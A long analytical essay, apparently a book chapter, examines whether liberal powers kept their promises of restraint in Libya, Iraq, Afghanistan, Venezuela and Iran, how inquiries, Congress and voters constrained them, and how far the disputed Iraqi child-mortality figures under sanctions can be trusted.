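Western leaders added promises of their own. David Cameron, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 21 March that the resolution gave no legal authority to remove Gaddafi by military means. A week later Barack Obama said on television that broadening the military mission to include regime change would be a mistake. In April they and Nicolas Sarkozy of France wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They added that a future for Libya with him in power was impossible to imagine, and that NATO must keep up its operations as long as he stayed. A campaign on those terms could probably have ended only with his departure.

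French aircraft struck first, on 19 March, and within a day Gaddafi's forces were retreating from Benghazi. NATO took command at the end of the month and bombed headquarters, including Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli. On 10 April, according to President Jacob Zuma of South Africa, Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan. The rebels rejected it because it left him in place, and NATO kept supporting them from the air. Three weeks later the Libyan government said that a strike had killed one of his sons and three grandchildren. France admitted in June that it had dropped weapons to the rebels, and Qatar later acknowledged that hundreds of its soldiers had been among them. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy leaving the town of Sirte. Rebels caught Gaddafi, who had been travelling in it, and killed him. NATO ended the operation eleven days later.

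The allies kept some of their limits. They sent no occupying army, and a UN commission of inquiry reported in 2012 that NATO had taken real care to spare civilians, although five of the strikes it examined had killed 60. But they broke the limit that protected the Libyan government. British and American voters would have punished their leaders for another occupation like Iraq's, but few would have minded the fall of a notorious dictator. This largely fits Patell and Guest's doubt that voters punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries.

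The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported on the Libya war in September 2016. It found that the British government had failed to recognise that the threat to civilians was smaller than claimed and that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. According to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*, the committee found that an intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", with no strategy for what came after. The committee observed that if the urgent aim was to save Benghazi, the coalition had achieved it in less than 24 hours. BusinessDay reported that the committee also concluded that political engagement might have brought protection, reform and even a change of regime at lower cost to Libya and Britain.

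### Could civilians have been safe under Gaddafi?

Kuperman went further than the committee in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (2013), arguing that Gaddafi was about to win when NATO intervened and that the war would otherwise have ended after about six weeks with roughly 1,000 dead. It lasted eight months, and by his estimate the death toll rose at least sevenfold. He denied that a massacre was coming, since government forces had not slaughtered civilians in the other towns they had retaken. Of 949 people wounded during the first seven weeks in the besieged city of Misrata, only 30 were women or children, which suggested to him that the army was aiming at fighters. He also thought NATO's conduct showed that it aimed to overthrow Gaddafi, since it attacked retreating troops, bombed forces in Sirte, where the population supported Gaddafi and was in no danger from him, and kept helping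 rebels who refused a ceasefire.

The case for intervening in Libya rests first on what leaders knew in March 2011. Cameron told MPs that Gaddafi had been bearing down on Benghazi and threatening to shoot people. Crispin Blunt, the Conservative who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, told Euronews (2016) that ministers had faced a "blood-curdling" assessment with Srebrenica on their minds. Gaddafi's guards had killed some 1,200 inmates at Abu Salim prison in 1996, so ministers had reason to take his threats seriously. Kuperman's figures for Misrata do not settle whether the threat was real, because the dead of Srebrenica were also nearly all men and boys. Asked about the evidence for a planned massacre, the Libya specialist Alison Pargeter told the committee that the time had been chaotic and events on the ground were difficult to establish.

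Defenders also say that saving Benghazi for a day was no use if Gaddafi could return a month later. His government announced a ceasefire on 18 March but kept fighting, and it shelled Misrata for weeks after the air strikes began. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces during the war, said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* that protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably" into confronting the regime, as people realised that protecting civilians almost certainly required it.

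Richards may well be right that protecting civilians required Gaddafi's removal. If so, leaders who said in March and April that they were not trying to remove him by force either had not thought the matter through or were not being candid. They could have gone back to the Security Council for wider authority, which Russia would presumably have refused. They could also have done more to pursue the African Union's offer, though nobody can know whether Gaddafi would have honoured it.

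Kuperman's counterfactual is stronger on the length of the war than on Benghazi itself. Libya's history after the war supports his side. The country had two rival governments by 2014 and went through another civil war. In *The Trouble With Regime Change*, Haass (2026) calls it a "quasi-failed state" and says that the massacre NATO set out to prevent "may or may not have materialized". Haass is not a pacifist, and he served on the National Security Council during the American invasion of Panama in 1989.

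### Interventions that stayed limited

In northern Iraq, outside powers protected people from a hostile regime without overthrowing it. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein crushed a Kurdish revolt, and well over a million Kurds fled toward Turkey and Iran. Many died of cold and disease in the mountains. American, British and French troops set up a safe area in the north, and most of the Kurds on the Turkish border went home within a couple of months. The ground troops left in July, but allied aircraft kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area until 2003. The UN never authorised this no-fly zone, as Middle East Eye notes, but the Kurds governed themselves under it for twelve years while Saddam remained in Baghdad. The CIA worked with his opponents there in the 1990s, so the allies did care whether he stayed in power. Benghazi would have been harder to defend in this way, because it has no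 mountains around it and Libya borders no NATO member. The allies also did not protect the Shia in southern Iraq, who had rebelled too after President George H. W. Bush urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam. Saddam's army killed large numbers of them.

In Sierra Leone in May 2000, rebels notorious for cutting off civilians' hands seized about 500 UN peacekeepers and threatened the capital, Freetown. Britain sent paratroopers to evacuate foreigners. Their commander, David Richards (later Lord Richards), went beyond his orders and helped the elected government defend the city, and British soldiers later trained its army. The war was over by January 2002. The British mission expanded, as the mission in Libya later would, but Sierra Leone's own government wanted the expansion.

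East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence in August 1999 by nearly four to one. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and drove most of the population from their homes. Indonesia came under heavy pressure, including an American suspension of military ties, and agreed to let in an international force. The Security Council authorised the force, led by Australia, three days later. The troops restored order within weeks and handed over to UN peacekeepers in February 2000. East Timor became independent in 2002.

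Few interventions have a better record than the one Australia led in East Timor in 1999. But in 1975 President Ford and Henry Kissinger had told Indonesia's President Suharto that they would not object to his invading the territory, and Australia had recognised Indonesia's annexation of it. Australia also kept pursuing its own interests after the intervention. According to a former Australian intelligence officer, its agents bugged the East Timorese cabinet office in 2004 while the two countries were negotiating over undersea gas.

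The governments in control of Sierra Leone and East Timor had agreed to let the troops in, though Indonesia, which controlled East Timor, did so reluctantly. These operations are good evidence that liberal powers can do a limited job and leave, but weaker evidence of how they treat a government they would like to see gone. A country that refused to join an AI coalition would be in that position.

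### How other governments read Libya

In June 2011 Zuma, whose government had voted for Resolution 1973, accused NATO of abusing it for regime change and assassination. He complained that others had dismissed Africa's own peace plan and used an African vote for a purpose Africans had not approved. African governments did not object to intervention as such. The African Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

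In November 2011 Brazil proposed a remedy, "responsibility while protecting", under which states would use force only as a last resort, keep strictly to their mandate and do no more harm than they prevented. The Security Council would also monitor how they carried out its resolutions. This addressed the weakest part of Resolution 1973, but Western governments received it coolly, and Brazil soon stopped promoting it. Monitoring would have restricted the intervening states little if they had meant to stay within their mandate, so their reluctance gave others some reason for suspicion. But they also had a legitimate worry that Russia and China could use monitoring to obstruct a campaign already under way.

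Syria's government was meanwhile killing protesters, at the start of a war that would kill several hundred thousand people. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the government but did not authorise force. Churkin told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from Libya. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. All three are democracies, and none had Russia's reasons to protect Damascus, which included arms sales and a naval base there. Their abstentions are therefore better evidence of lost trust than Russia's veto, since Libya gave Moscow an excuse for a veto it may have wanted to cast anyway. The damage was not permanent everywhere, as India and South Africa voted for another draft that Russia and China vetoed in February 2012.

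### What inquiries can establish

An inquiry can question ministers, read papers that journalists cannot get, and establish what decision-makers knew at the time. The British committee did this well enough to hold Cameron, a prime minister from its chairman's own party, ultimately responsible. Gaddafi's Libya never held a similar public inquiry into its own wars. H. A. Hellyer, a specialist on Arab politics, called the committee's existence "something to celebrate" in The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report* (2016), but found its report "critically flawed".

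Inquiries are much less reliable on what would have happened without the intervention. The committee could show that ministers had weak evidence of a coming massacre, but it could not show that no massacre would have occurred.

Inquiries also come late. According to UK Parliament's *Libya*, the British inquiry opened in July 2015, more than four years after the first air strikes, and published its findings fourteen months later. Cameron declined to give evidence in person and had left office by the time the report appeared. The government's reply in November 2016 accepted many of the recommendations about Libya's future but rejected the criticism of the decision to intervene, according to Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016). In Rwanda, France had backed the government whose allies carried out the genocide. A commission of historians found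 that France bore heavy responsibilities, but not until 2021, 27 years after the killing. The Netherlands did better, in that its whole cabinet resigned in 2002 when an official study criticised the Dutch role at Srebrenica, but this too came seven years after the massacre.

The people most affected have little say in what gets investigated. Lawyers for Justice in Libya (2016) welcomed the committee's work but was "extremely disappointed" by how little attention it paid to human rights. Middle East Eye's *A purely British exercise* criticises the inquiry for being solely British. MPs could not summon American or French officials, and Britain was never the strongest member of the coalition. Congressional committees spent years investigating the September 2012 attack in Benghazi that killed four Americans, but Congress held no comparable inquiry into how a mandate to protect Libyans had ended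 in the overthrow of their government.

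## What investigations found about regime-change wars since 1991

At the end of February 1991, President George H. W. Bush halted the American army once the Iraqis had left Kuwait, although it could have gone on to Baghdad. The Security Council had authorised force to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Haass attributes much of Bush's decision to stop to the invasion of Panama fourteen months earlier. Panama was small and fairly friendly, and the United States had more than 25,000 troops there, yet 23 American servicemen died in removing its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Colin Powell, the senior American military officer, kept telling colleagues that soldiers could capture a leader but not replace a political system. Both the mandate and the fear of a difficult occupation were reasons to stop, so nobody can say whether the mandate alone would have been enough.

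### Afghanistan

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, George W. Bush told the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. After the bombing began in October, he said he would reconsider if they gave up Osama bin Laden, but they refused. The legal case for the war was as strong as that for almost any American war since 1945, because Congress had authorised force against the attackers and those who harboured them, and the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence.

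American aims in Afghanistan soon grew. In December 2001 Taliban commanders offered to surrender Kandahar, their last stronghold, on terms that might have let their leader, Mullah Omar, live quietly at home. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, ruled that out. By April 2002 Bush was comparing American plans for the country to the Marshall Plan, and the United States spent the next two decades building an army, courts, schools and an elected government there.

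Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008. Its 2021 report, *What We Need to Learn*, described the reconstruction as twenty one-year efforts rather than one twenty-year effort, and found that American politics shaped the timetables more than Afghan conditions did. SIGAR credited the programme with better literacy and lower child mortality, but doubted that the gains would last. Its final report, in December 2025, put reconstruction spending at about $148 billion, including at least $26 billion lost to waste, fraud and abuse. It concluded that the mission had promised stability and democracy and delivered neither. The *Washington Post* had to sue for SIGAR's interviews with officials, who were much gloomier in private than in public. In one interview, Douglas Lute, who had coordinated the war from the White House, said, "We didn't know what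 we were doing."

Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the fighting killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan, including about 46,000 civilians. The estimate combines UN records, official figures and press reports, so it misses unrecorded deaths and those from disease and hunger.

In February 2020, the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha. The United States promised to withdraw all its forces within fourteen months and not to intervene in Afghanistan's domestic affairs. The Taliban promised to prevent al-Qaeda from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and to begin talks with the Afghan government, which took no part in the negotiations. Joe Biden completed the withdrawal four months late, in August 2021, the month the Taliban retook Kabul. SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, later judged that the agreement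 and Biden's decision to go through with it were the most important reason for the Afghan army's collapse.

The United States therefore made a fairly precise promise of restraint to a non-liberal movement and, apart from the delay, withdrew as promised. Afghans who had relied on American support lost the most, including the girls whom the Taliban then barred from secondary school. But the Taliban had won that promise by fighting for nearly twenty years, which a society facing a decisive AI lead could not do. The agreement also appointed no one to decide whether either side had broken it. When an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader in Kabul in July 2022, the US government said the Taliban had broken the agreement by sheltering him, and the Taliban said the strike had broken it.

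### The case for invading Iraq

The United States and Britain based their legal argument for the 2003 invasion of Iraq on three Security Council resolutions. The Council authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and in 1991 it made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, it found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments argued that Iraq's continued failure to comply revived the 1990 authorisation. But when the Council adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured members that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. He also said that it would not stop a state from acting if the Council failed to. Britain sought a further resolution but gave up when it could not get the votes.

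Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had both told Saddam Hussein that he could stay if he disarmed. Bush said in October 2002 that full compliance would signal that the regime had changed. Blair told the House of Commons in February 2003 that even then Saddam could save his regime by meeting the UN's demands. Iraq had let inspectors back in, though it left many questions about its old weapons stocks unanswered. On 7 March the chief inspector, Hans Blix, said he needed months to finish. Ten days later Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country.

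The Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian experts, searched Iraq for more than a year. Its 2004 report found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had ended its nuclear programme the same year. Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and he had been vague about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

Iraq had met the central condition, disarmament, and the United States and its allies still overthrew its government. A defender of the invasion can fairly answer that Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years and that Resolution 1441 required full cooperation as well as disarmament. But the states that wanted him gone judged whether he had complied, and they did so before the inspectors had finished. Aschenbrenner's offer to China would likewise leave the side making the offer to judge whether China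 had complied.

### Error and deception

A government that attacks because of an honest mistake poses a different danger from one that lies, because better intelligence might correct the mistake. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main judgments in the American intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. The committee blamed groupthink and found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their views. One important source, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had invented his story of mobile germ-weapon laboratories.

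The committee's 2008 report compared the administration's speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Much of what officials said about weapons matched the agencies' assessments, although the speeches often left out doubts and dissents. But officials also implied that Saddam was a partner of al-Qaeda and might give it weapons, which the intelligence did not support. Two Republicans joined the Democratic majority in approving the report, while other Republicans objected that Democrats had made similar statements before the war.

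In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016, seven years after it began. It found that Britain had joined the invasion of Iraq before exhausting peaceful options. In July 2002, eight months before the invasion, Blair had written to Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." The inquiry also found that ministers had presented the threat with "a certainty that was not justified", but it did not find that Blair's office had improperly influenced the published intelligence. Chilcot did not rule on whether the war was lawful, but called the way the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory".

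The inquiries suggest that the belief in Iraqi weapons was mostly a mistake, that both governments exaggerated their certainty, and that the claim of a link to al-Qaeda came closest to deception. The errors leaned in one direction because both governments wanted a reason to act and examined the evidence against Saddam far less strictly than the evidence in his favour. If a stronger state's assurance lapses when it believes the other state has cheated, the same bias could end the assurance even if nobody lies.

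### Counting Iraq's dead

Iraq Body Count, a project based in Britain, adds up civilian deaths from press, hospital and morgue reports. It has names and dates for many victims but misses deaths that nobody reported. In household surveys, interviewers ask a sample of families who has died, and researchers compare the death rates before and after the invasion and scale up the difference to the whole population. Les Roberts and colleagues (2004) and Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (2006) published two of these surveys in *The Lancet*. Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization ran the larger Iraq Family Health Survey, and Amy Hagopian and colleagues published another survey in 2013.

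| Estimate | Method | Period from March 2003 | Deaths (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Reported civilian deaths from violence | To June 2006 | About 48,000 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 988 households | To September 2004 | 98,000 excess (8,000–194,000) |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households | To June 2006 | 151,000 violent (104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 households | To July 2006 | 655,000 excess (393,000–943,000) |
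| Hagopian and colleagues | 2,000 households | To June 2011 | 405,000 excess (48,000–751,000) |

Burnham's team estimated that about 601,000 of the deaths were violent, four times the Family Health Survey's figure for nearly the same period. The team had visited only 47 places, and critics thought its method favoured houses near busy streets, where bombs were more common. An American association of pollsters censured Burnham for withholding details of his methods. The Family Health Survey's figure may be too low, because families might not tell a government interviewer that a militia had killed their son. The lower survey figures look more reliable, and they still imply well over 100,000 violent deaths in a little over three years.

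In Iraq Body Count's data for the first five years, coalition forces caused about 12% of the civilian deaths, and for most of the rest nobody could identify the killers. But the invaders were responsible for public order, and Haass lists their disbanding of the Iraqi army among the decisions that left nobody in authority. He also notes that Iraq is now a functioning country with recognisable democratic features. American forces left at the end of 2011, the date Bush had agreed with the Iraqi government, but returned in 2014 at its request to fight Islamic State.

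### Venezuela

Donald Trump said in 2016 that the United States must abandon "nation building and regime change", and he still mocked the "nation-builders" in a 2025 speech in Saudi Arabia (Sullivan 2026, *Trump said ‘we must abandon the failed policy of nation building’*). On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Two days before the raid, Venezuelan television broadcast an interview in which Maduro offered to talk about drugs and oil.

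The administration called the raid a law-enforcement operation in which soldiers helped arrest Maduro, who was under American indictment. An indictment does not give a state the right to send troops into another country without that country's consent, and *The Limits of Trump's Regime Capture Strategy from Venezuela to Cuba* (Larratt-Smith 2026) calls the operation "likely illegal". No Americans died. Venezuela's interior minister said the raid killed about 100 people, and Cuba said 32 of them were Cuban officers. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, complained that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators weeks earlier that their campaign against Maduro was not about regime change.

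In one sense Venezuela's regime did not change. On 5 January Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over on the orders of the country's top court, and the rest of his government stayed. Trump said the United States would run the country until "a proper transition" took place, but he passed over the opposition, whose candidate the United States had recognised as the winner of the 2024 election. The United States instead pressed Rodríguez to open the oil industry to American companies and to loosen her ties with China, Cuba, Iran and Russia.

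Eleven months later, Venezuelans still had no election date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). In October, a State Department official said Venezuela would first renew its top court and then its electoral authority. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, and a six-month period for calling a vote would begin. Neither government has said what happens if the first step is late. Rodríguez told the broadcaster Telesur that it would be "irresponsible" to vote before the country had rebuilt its material foundations, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who returned from exile on 25 October, is not part of the official dialogue.

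Rodríguez's government has survived by being useful to the United States, much as communist Yugoslavia did. Its survival does little to support the view that liberal powers crusade against regimes because those regimes are illiberal. This may somewhat reassure other non-liberal rulers, but their subjects have less reason for reassurance, because an American promise of a democratic transition has so far produced an oil agreement and a roadmap without dates.

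### Iran

The United States attacked Iran twice in nine months, each time while the two governments were negotiating. By June 2025, seven years after Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, their envoys had held five rounds of talks and scheduled a sixth for 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. On 19 June Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and less than three days later American bombers hit three nuclear sites. The Iranian rights group HRANA counted 1,190 people killed in Iran over twelve days, mostly by Israeli strikes. At least 436 of the dead were civilians.

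In February 2026 the two sides met again in Geneva. Oman, the mediator, announced significant progress and said further technical talks would take place the following week. Two days after the meeting, on 28 February, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The administration cited the president's constitutional powers and, at the UN, self-defence. Neither Congress nor the Security Council had authorised the attack, and a claim of self-defence normally requires that an armed attack has occurred or is at least imminent.

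The stated aims shifted within days. An hour into the bombing, Trump told Iranians to "seize control of your destiny". According to DW's *The checkered history of US regime change operations* (2026), he first wanted to end the nuclear and military threat and remove the weakened regime, but by 2 March Hegseth was denying that this was "a so-called regime change war". Khamenei's son succeeded his father, which *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives*, by the conflict monitor ACLED, interprets as a signal of defiance.

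HRANA had documented 3,636 deaths in Iran by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians, according to KSL's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*. Hengaw, a Kurdish rights group, puts the number killed at 7,650. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed about 160 people. Trump initially blamed Iran, but Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports an internal Pentagon finding that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school, and a UN mission's finding that it was "the intended point of impact". The strike could still have been a mistake, since two sources told Reuters that the military may have used outdated targeting data. But the Pentagon has not published its conclusions, and the United States has not accepted responsibility.

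The fighting paused with a ceasefire on 7 April, and the two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June that was supposed to lead to a lasting truce. El Cronista's *23 US troops dead, 865 wounded* reports that the agreement collapsed in early July after Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, followed by American strikes. By that account Iran defaulted first, so the collapse is weak evidence that American promises are unreliable. The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 did more damage to American credibility. Trump had made no formal promise to hold fire during talks, but Iran's government has twice come under attack while negotiating and will find it hard to treat the next American offer as a sign that it is safe.

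By December the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was restricting traffic through the strait. Qatar was still trying to mediate, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026) reports that on 1 December Trump called a deal no longer necessary and said he was not seeking to change Iran's leadership but would not mind if it happened.

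### The case for regime change

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018–19, thinks critics of regime change choose their examples selectively. In *When Regimes Must Change* (2026), he counts Germany, Japan, Grenada and Panama as successes, and arguably Afghanistan and Iraq too. He sees regime change as a tool that a state should judge by its costs and its chances of success. If a hostile government will not change its behaviour, he thinks the remaining option is to replace it. He thought the opposition could have taken over in Caracas, as the winner of Panama's annulled election did in 1989.

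There is also a humanitarian argument for intervention. HRANA says Iranian forces killed more than 7,000 people while suppressing protests in December and January, roughly twice as many deaths as it documented in the first weeks of the war. Haass believes most Iranians would welcome a new regime. A promise never to interfere would have required the United States to stand by, as other governments did in Rwanda.

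Nine days before the Iran war, Bolton wrote that a successor regime worse than the existing one was "nearly inconceivable". So far, much the same regime is in power, and the country has been bombed. Bolton can reply that his plan was different, since he wanted Washington to equip the opposition and win over defectors, and he had complained that Trump's White House was "winging it". But almost any failure can be blamed on bad execution, and the target country cannot choose who carries out the plan.

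Haass would allow regime change rarely, and only after asking whether it is possible, whether the United States can afford it given its other priorities, and whether a better and viable alternative is likely to emerge. He would also ask whether Americans will stay for a long time at considerable cost, and whether their involvement would be decisive and welcome. Panama meets these conditions fairly well. Afghanistan failed despite twenty years of American involvement, and Libya had almost none. These questions all concern whether the policy will work, so a president could answer yes to every one and still be breaking a promise to the government he removes.

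### Congress, courts, allies and voters

Congress authorised the Afghan war with one dissenting vote and the Iraq war by large majorities, so it did not restrain the president in either case. Since then presidents have relied more on their own powers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. In 2011 Barack Obama's lawyers argued that bombing Libya was too limited to count as "hostilities".

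After the Venezuela raid, the Senate voted 52–47 to advance a measure against further military action. Six days later two Republicans changed sides, and Vice-President JD Vance broke the tie to defeat it (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Opponents of the Iran war had more success. In June 2026 the House passed a resolution directing Trump to end the war, and the Senate adopted the resolution on June 23 (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

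Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* reports that Trump ignored the resolution. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, and administrations of both parties have held that such resolutions cannot bind him. A joint resolution would have the force of law, but he could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. So in practice a president can keep a war going with the support of just over a third of either chamber. Congress can also refuse to fund a war, as it did in 1973 to end American bombing in Indochina. Senator Tim Kaine says Democrats are considering this.

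Courts have mostly declined to intervene. They dismissed suits against the wars in Kosovo and Iraq without deciding whether the president had acted lawfully. In 1973 a federal judge ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia, but higher courts blocked his order.

Allies have made wars harder without preventing them. France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross its territory. In 2026 Spain denied the use of its bases for attacks on Iran, and Britain at first did the same. The best example of restraint is Syria in 2013, when the British parliament, with Iraq in mind, voted against joining air strikes. Obama then asked Congress for approval, looked likely to lose the vote, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. This check depended on Obama's choice to ask Congress, and Trump bombed Syria in 2017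 without asking.

Voters act more slowly. Bush and Blair both won re-election after invading Iraq. When Democrats took Congress in 2006, largely because of the war, Bush sent more troops. In November 2026 Democrats again won both chambers, with 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. Sixteen days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 51 to 48 against another resolution to end the Iran war.

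The war almost certainly contributed to the midterm result, but it is hard to say how much. Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* reports exit polls in which 74% of voters called the war a crucial or major factor and 62% called it the wrong decision. The AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters also found about six in ten against it, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and CBS News (2026) explained the result mainly by the economy. The war had raised fuel prices, so voters angry about petrol may have been voting against both the war and the state of the economy.

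Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, reports that the war had killed 23 American service members and wounded 865 by the end of October. The raid on Caracas killed no American service members, and Larratt-Smith found Americans almost evenly divided over it. The difference suggests that voters punish a war's harm to themselves much more than its illegality or its harm to foreigners. If the Iran war had been as quick as the capture of Maduro and had done as little harm to Americans, the Republicans would probably have lost far fewer votes.

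## What statistical studies show about sanctions

Sanctions put none of the imposing country's soldiers at risk, so voters who mainly punish governments for harm to themselves have little reason to object. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, report that the share of countries under sanctions of some kind by the United States, the European Union or the UN rose from an average of 8% in the 1960s to 25% in 2010–22.

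Comprehensive sanctions cut off nearly all trade and finance with a country, as UN sanctions did to Iraq in 1990. Targeted sanctions freeze the assets of named people and companies, stop named people from travelling, or ban particular goods such as arms. Secondary sanctions punish outsiders who deal with the target. For example, a Greek shipping firm might lose access to dollar payments because it did business with the target, even if that business is legal in Greece. Few states besides the United States can make that threat, because few have a currency that foreign banks cannot do without.

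Governments that impose sanctions usually promise to spare civilians, often by exempting food and medicine, and to lift the sanctions when the target meets a stated condition. A target that does not believe the sanctions will be lifted has little reason to comply.

### Iraq and the terms of relief

The UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. This promise was fairly exact, but because it required the Council's agreement, the United States could veto a finding that Iraq had complied.

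Less than seven weeks later, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. His secretary of state, James Baker, said much the same (the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, has compiled their remarks). Britain took the same position, according to MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991). Fletcher and Theodoulou pointed out in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (1991) that Baker had gone beyond the ceasefire resolution. In 1992 Bush offered to seek an end to sanctions for "a new leadership in Baghdad" that accepted the UN's terms (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

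The next administration took a similar line. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said that Iraq had to comply with every Council resolution, and that overwhelming evidence showed Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. Paragraph 21 of the ceasefire resolution, which covers sales to Iraq, mentions all relevant resolutions, but paragraph 22, which covers Iraq's exports, mentions only disarmament and the compensation programme. MERIP (1995) describes Council members arguing over the two paragraphs two years before Albright's speech. In a letter circulated by the United Nations, Iraq correctly complained that she had contradicted paragraph 22.

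That November Bill Clinton said sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. When reporters asked what Clinton meant, his spokesman said that compliance was still the test but that nothing in Saddam's behaviour suggested he would comply, according to the transcript at the American Presidency Project.

Albright had a serious case against Iraq, which had blocked inspectors, falsified evidence and hidden much of its biological weapons programme until a senior official defected in 1995. The Council never found that Iraq had complied, so strictly speaking the United States never broke the promise in paragraph 22, but it announced in advance that it did not intend to keep that promise. Saddam might have obstructed the inspectors anyway, but American officials had removed one of his main reasons to stop. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, about six weeks after American troops took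 Baghdad and some twelve years after Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons.

### The child-mortality surveys

The sanctions exempted medicine from the start and food soon afterwards, but Iraq imported about 70% of its food and could not sell oil to pay for it. The Security Council offered to let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to buy relief supplies. Baghdad refused for five years, by Albright's account, and accepted in 1996. In *Videotaped Remarks on Expansion of United Nations Security Council Resolution 986* (1998), Clinton blamed Saddam for Iraqis' suffering and backed a plan to more than double the permitted sales.

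In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed about 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq with Saddam's government, which supplied the interviewers. The interviewers asked women when each of their children had been born and, if any had died, when. Researchers calculated that deaths before the age of five had risen from 59 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died in 1991–98 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Many people repeated this comparison with a hypothetical trend as a count of children killed by sanctions.

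Because women report births and deaths from many years back, researchers can check earlier surveys against later ones. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 results with surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, each covering 18,000 to 36,000 households. None of the three later surveys showed a large, lasting rise in child mortality after 1990, and all put the rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted.

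A smaller survey in Baghdad in 1995 provides some supporting evidence. The Iraqi government supplied the field staff for that survey too, and it produced an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When teams with foreign supervisors went back to the mothers, they could not confirm many of the deaths and found that some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

The later surveys have weaknesses too. The organisers of the 2004 survey thought families were leaving out dead children and had every household interviewed again, but the child death rates still came out low. Older women also tend to under-report deaths from long ago. These problems could hide part of a rise in child deaths, but they could hardly hide a doubling in all three surveys. In 2009 the UN raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–05 from 57 years to 70. Deliberate fraud is the most likely explanation for the 1999 figures,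 but this remains an inference, since Dyson and Cetorelli cannot say whether anyone falsified the answers during the interviews or when entering the data.

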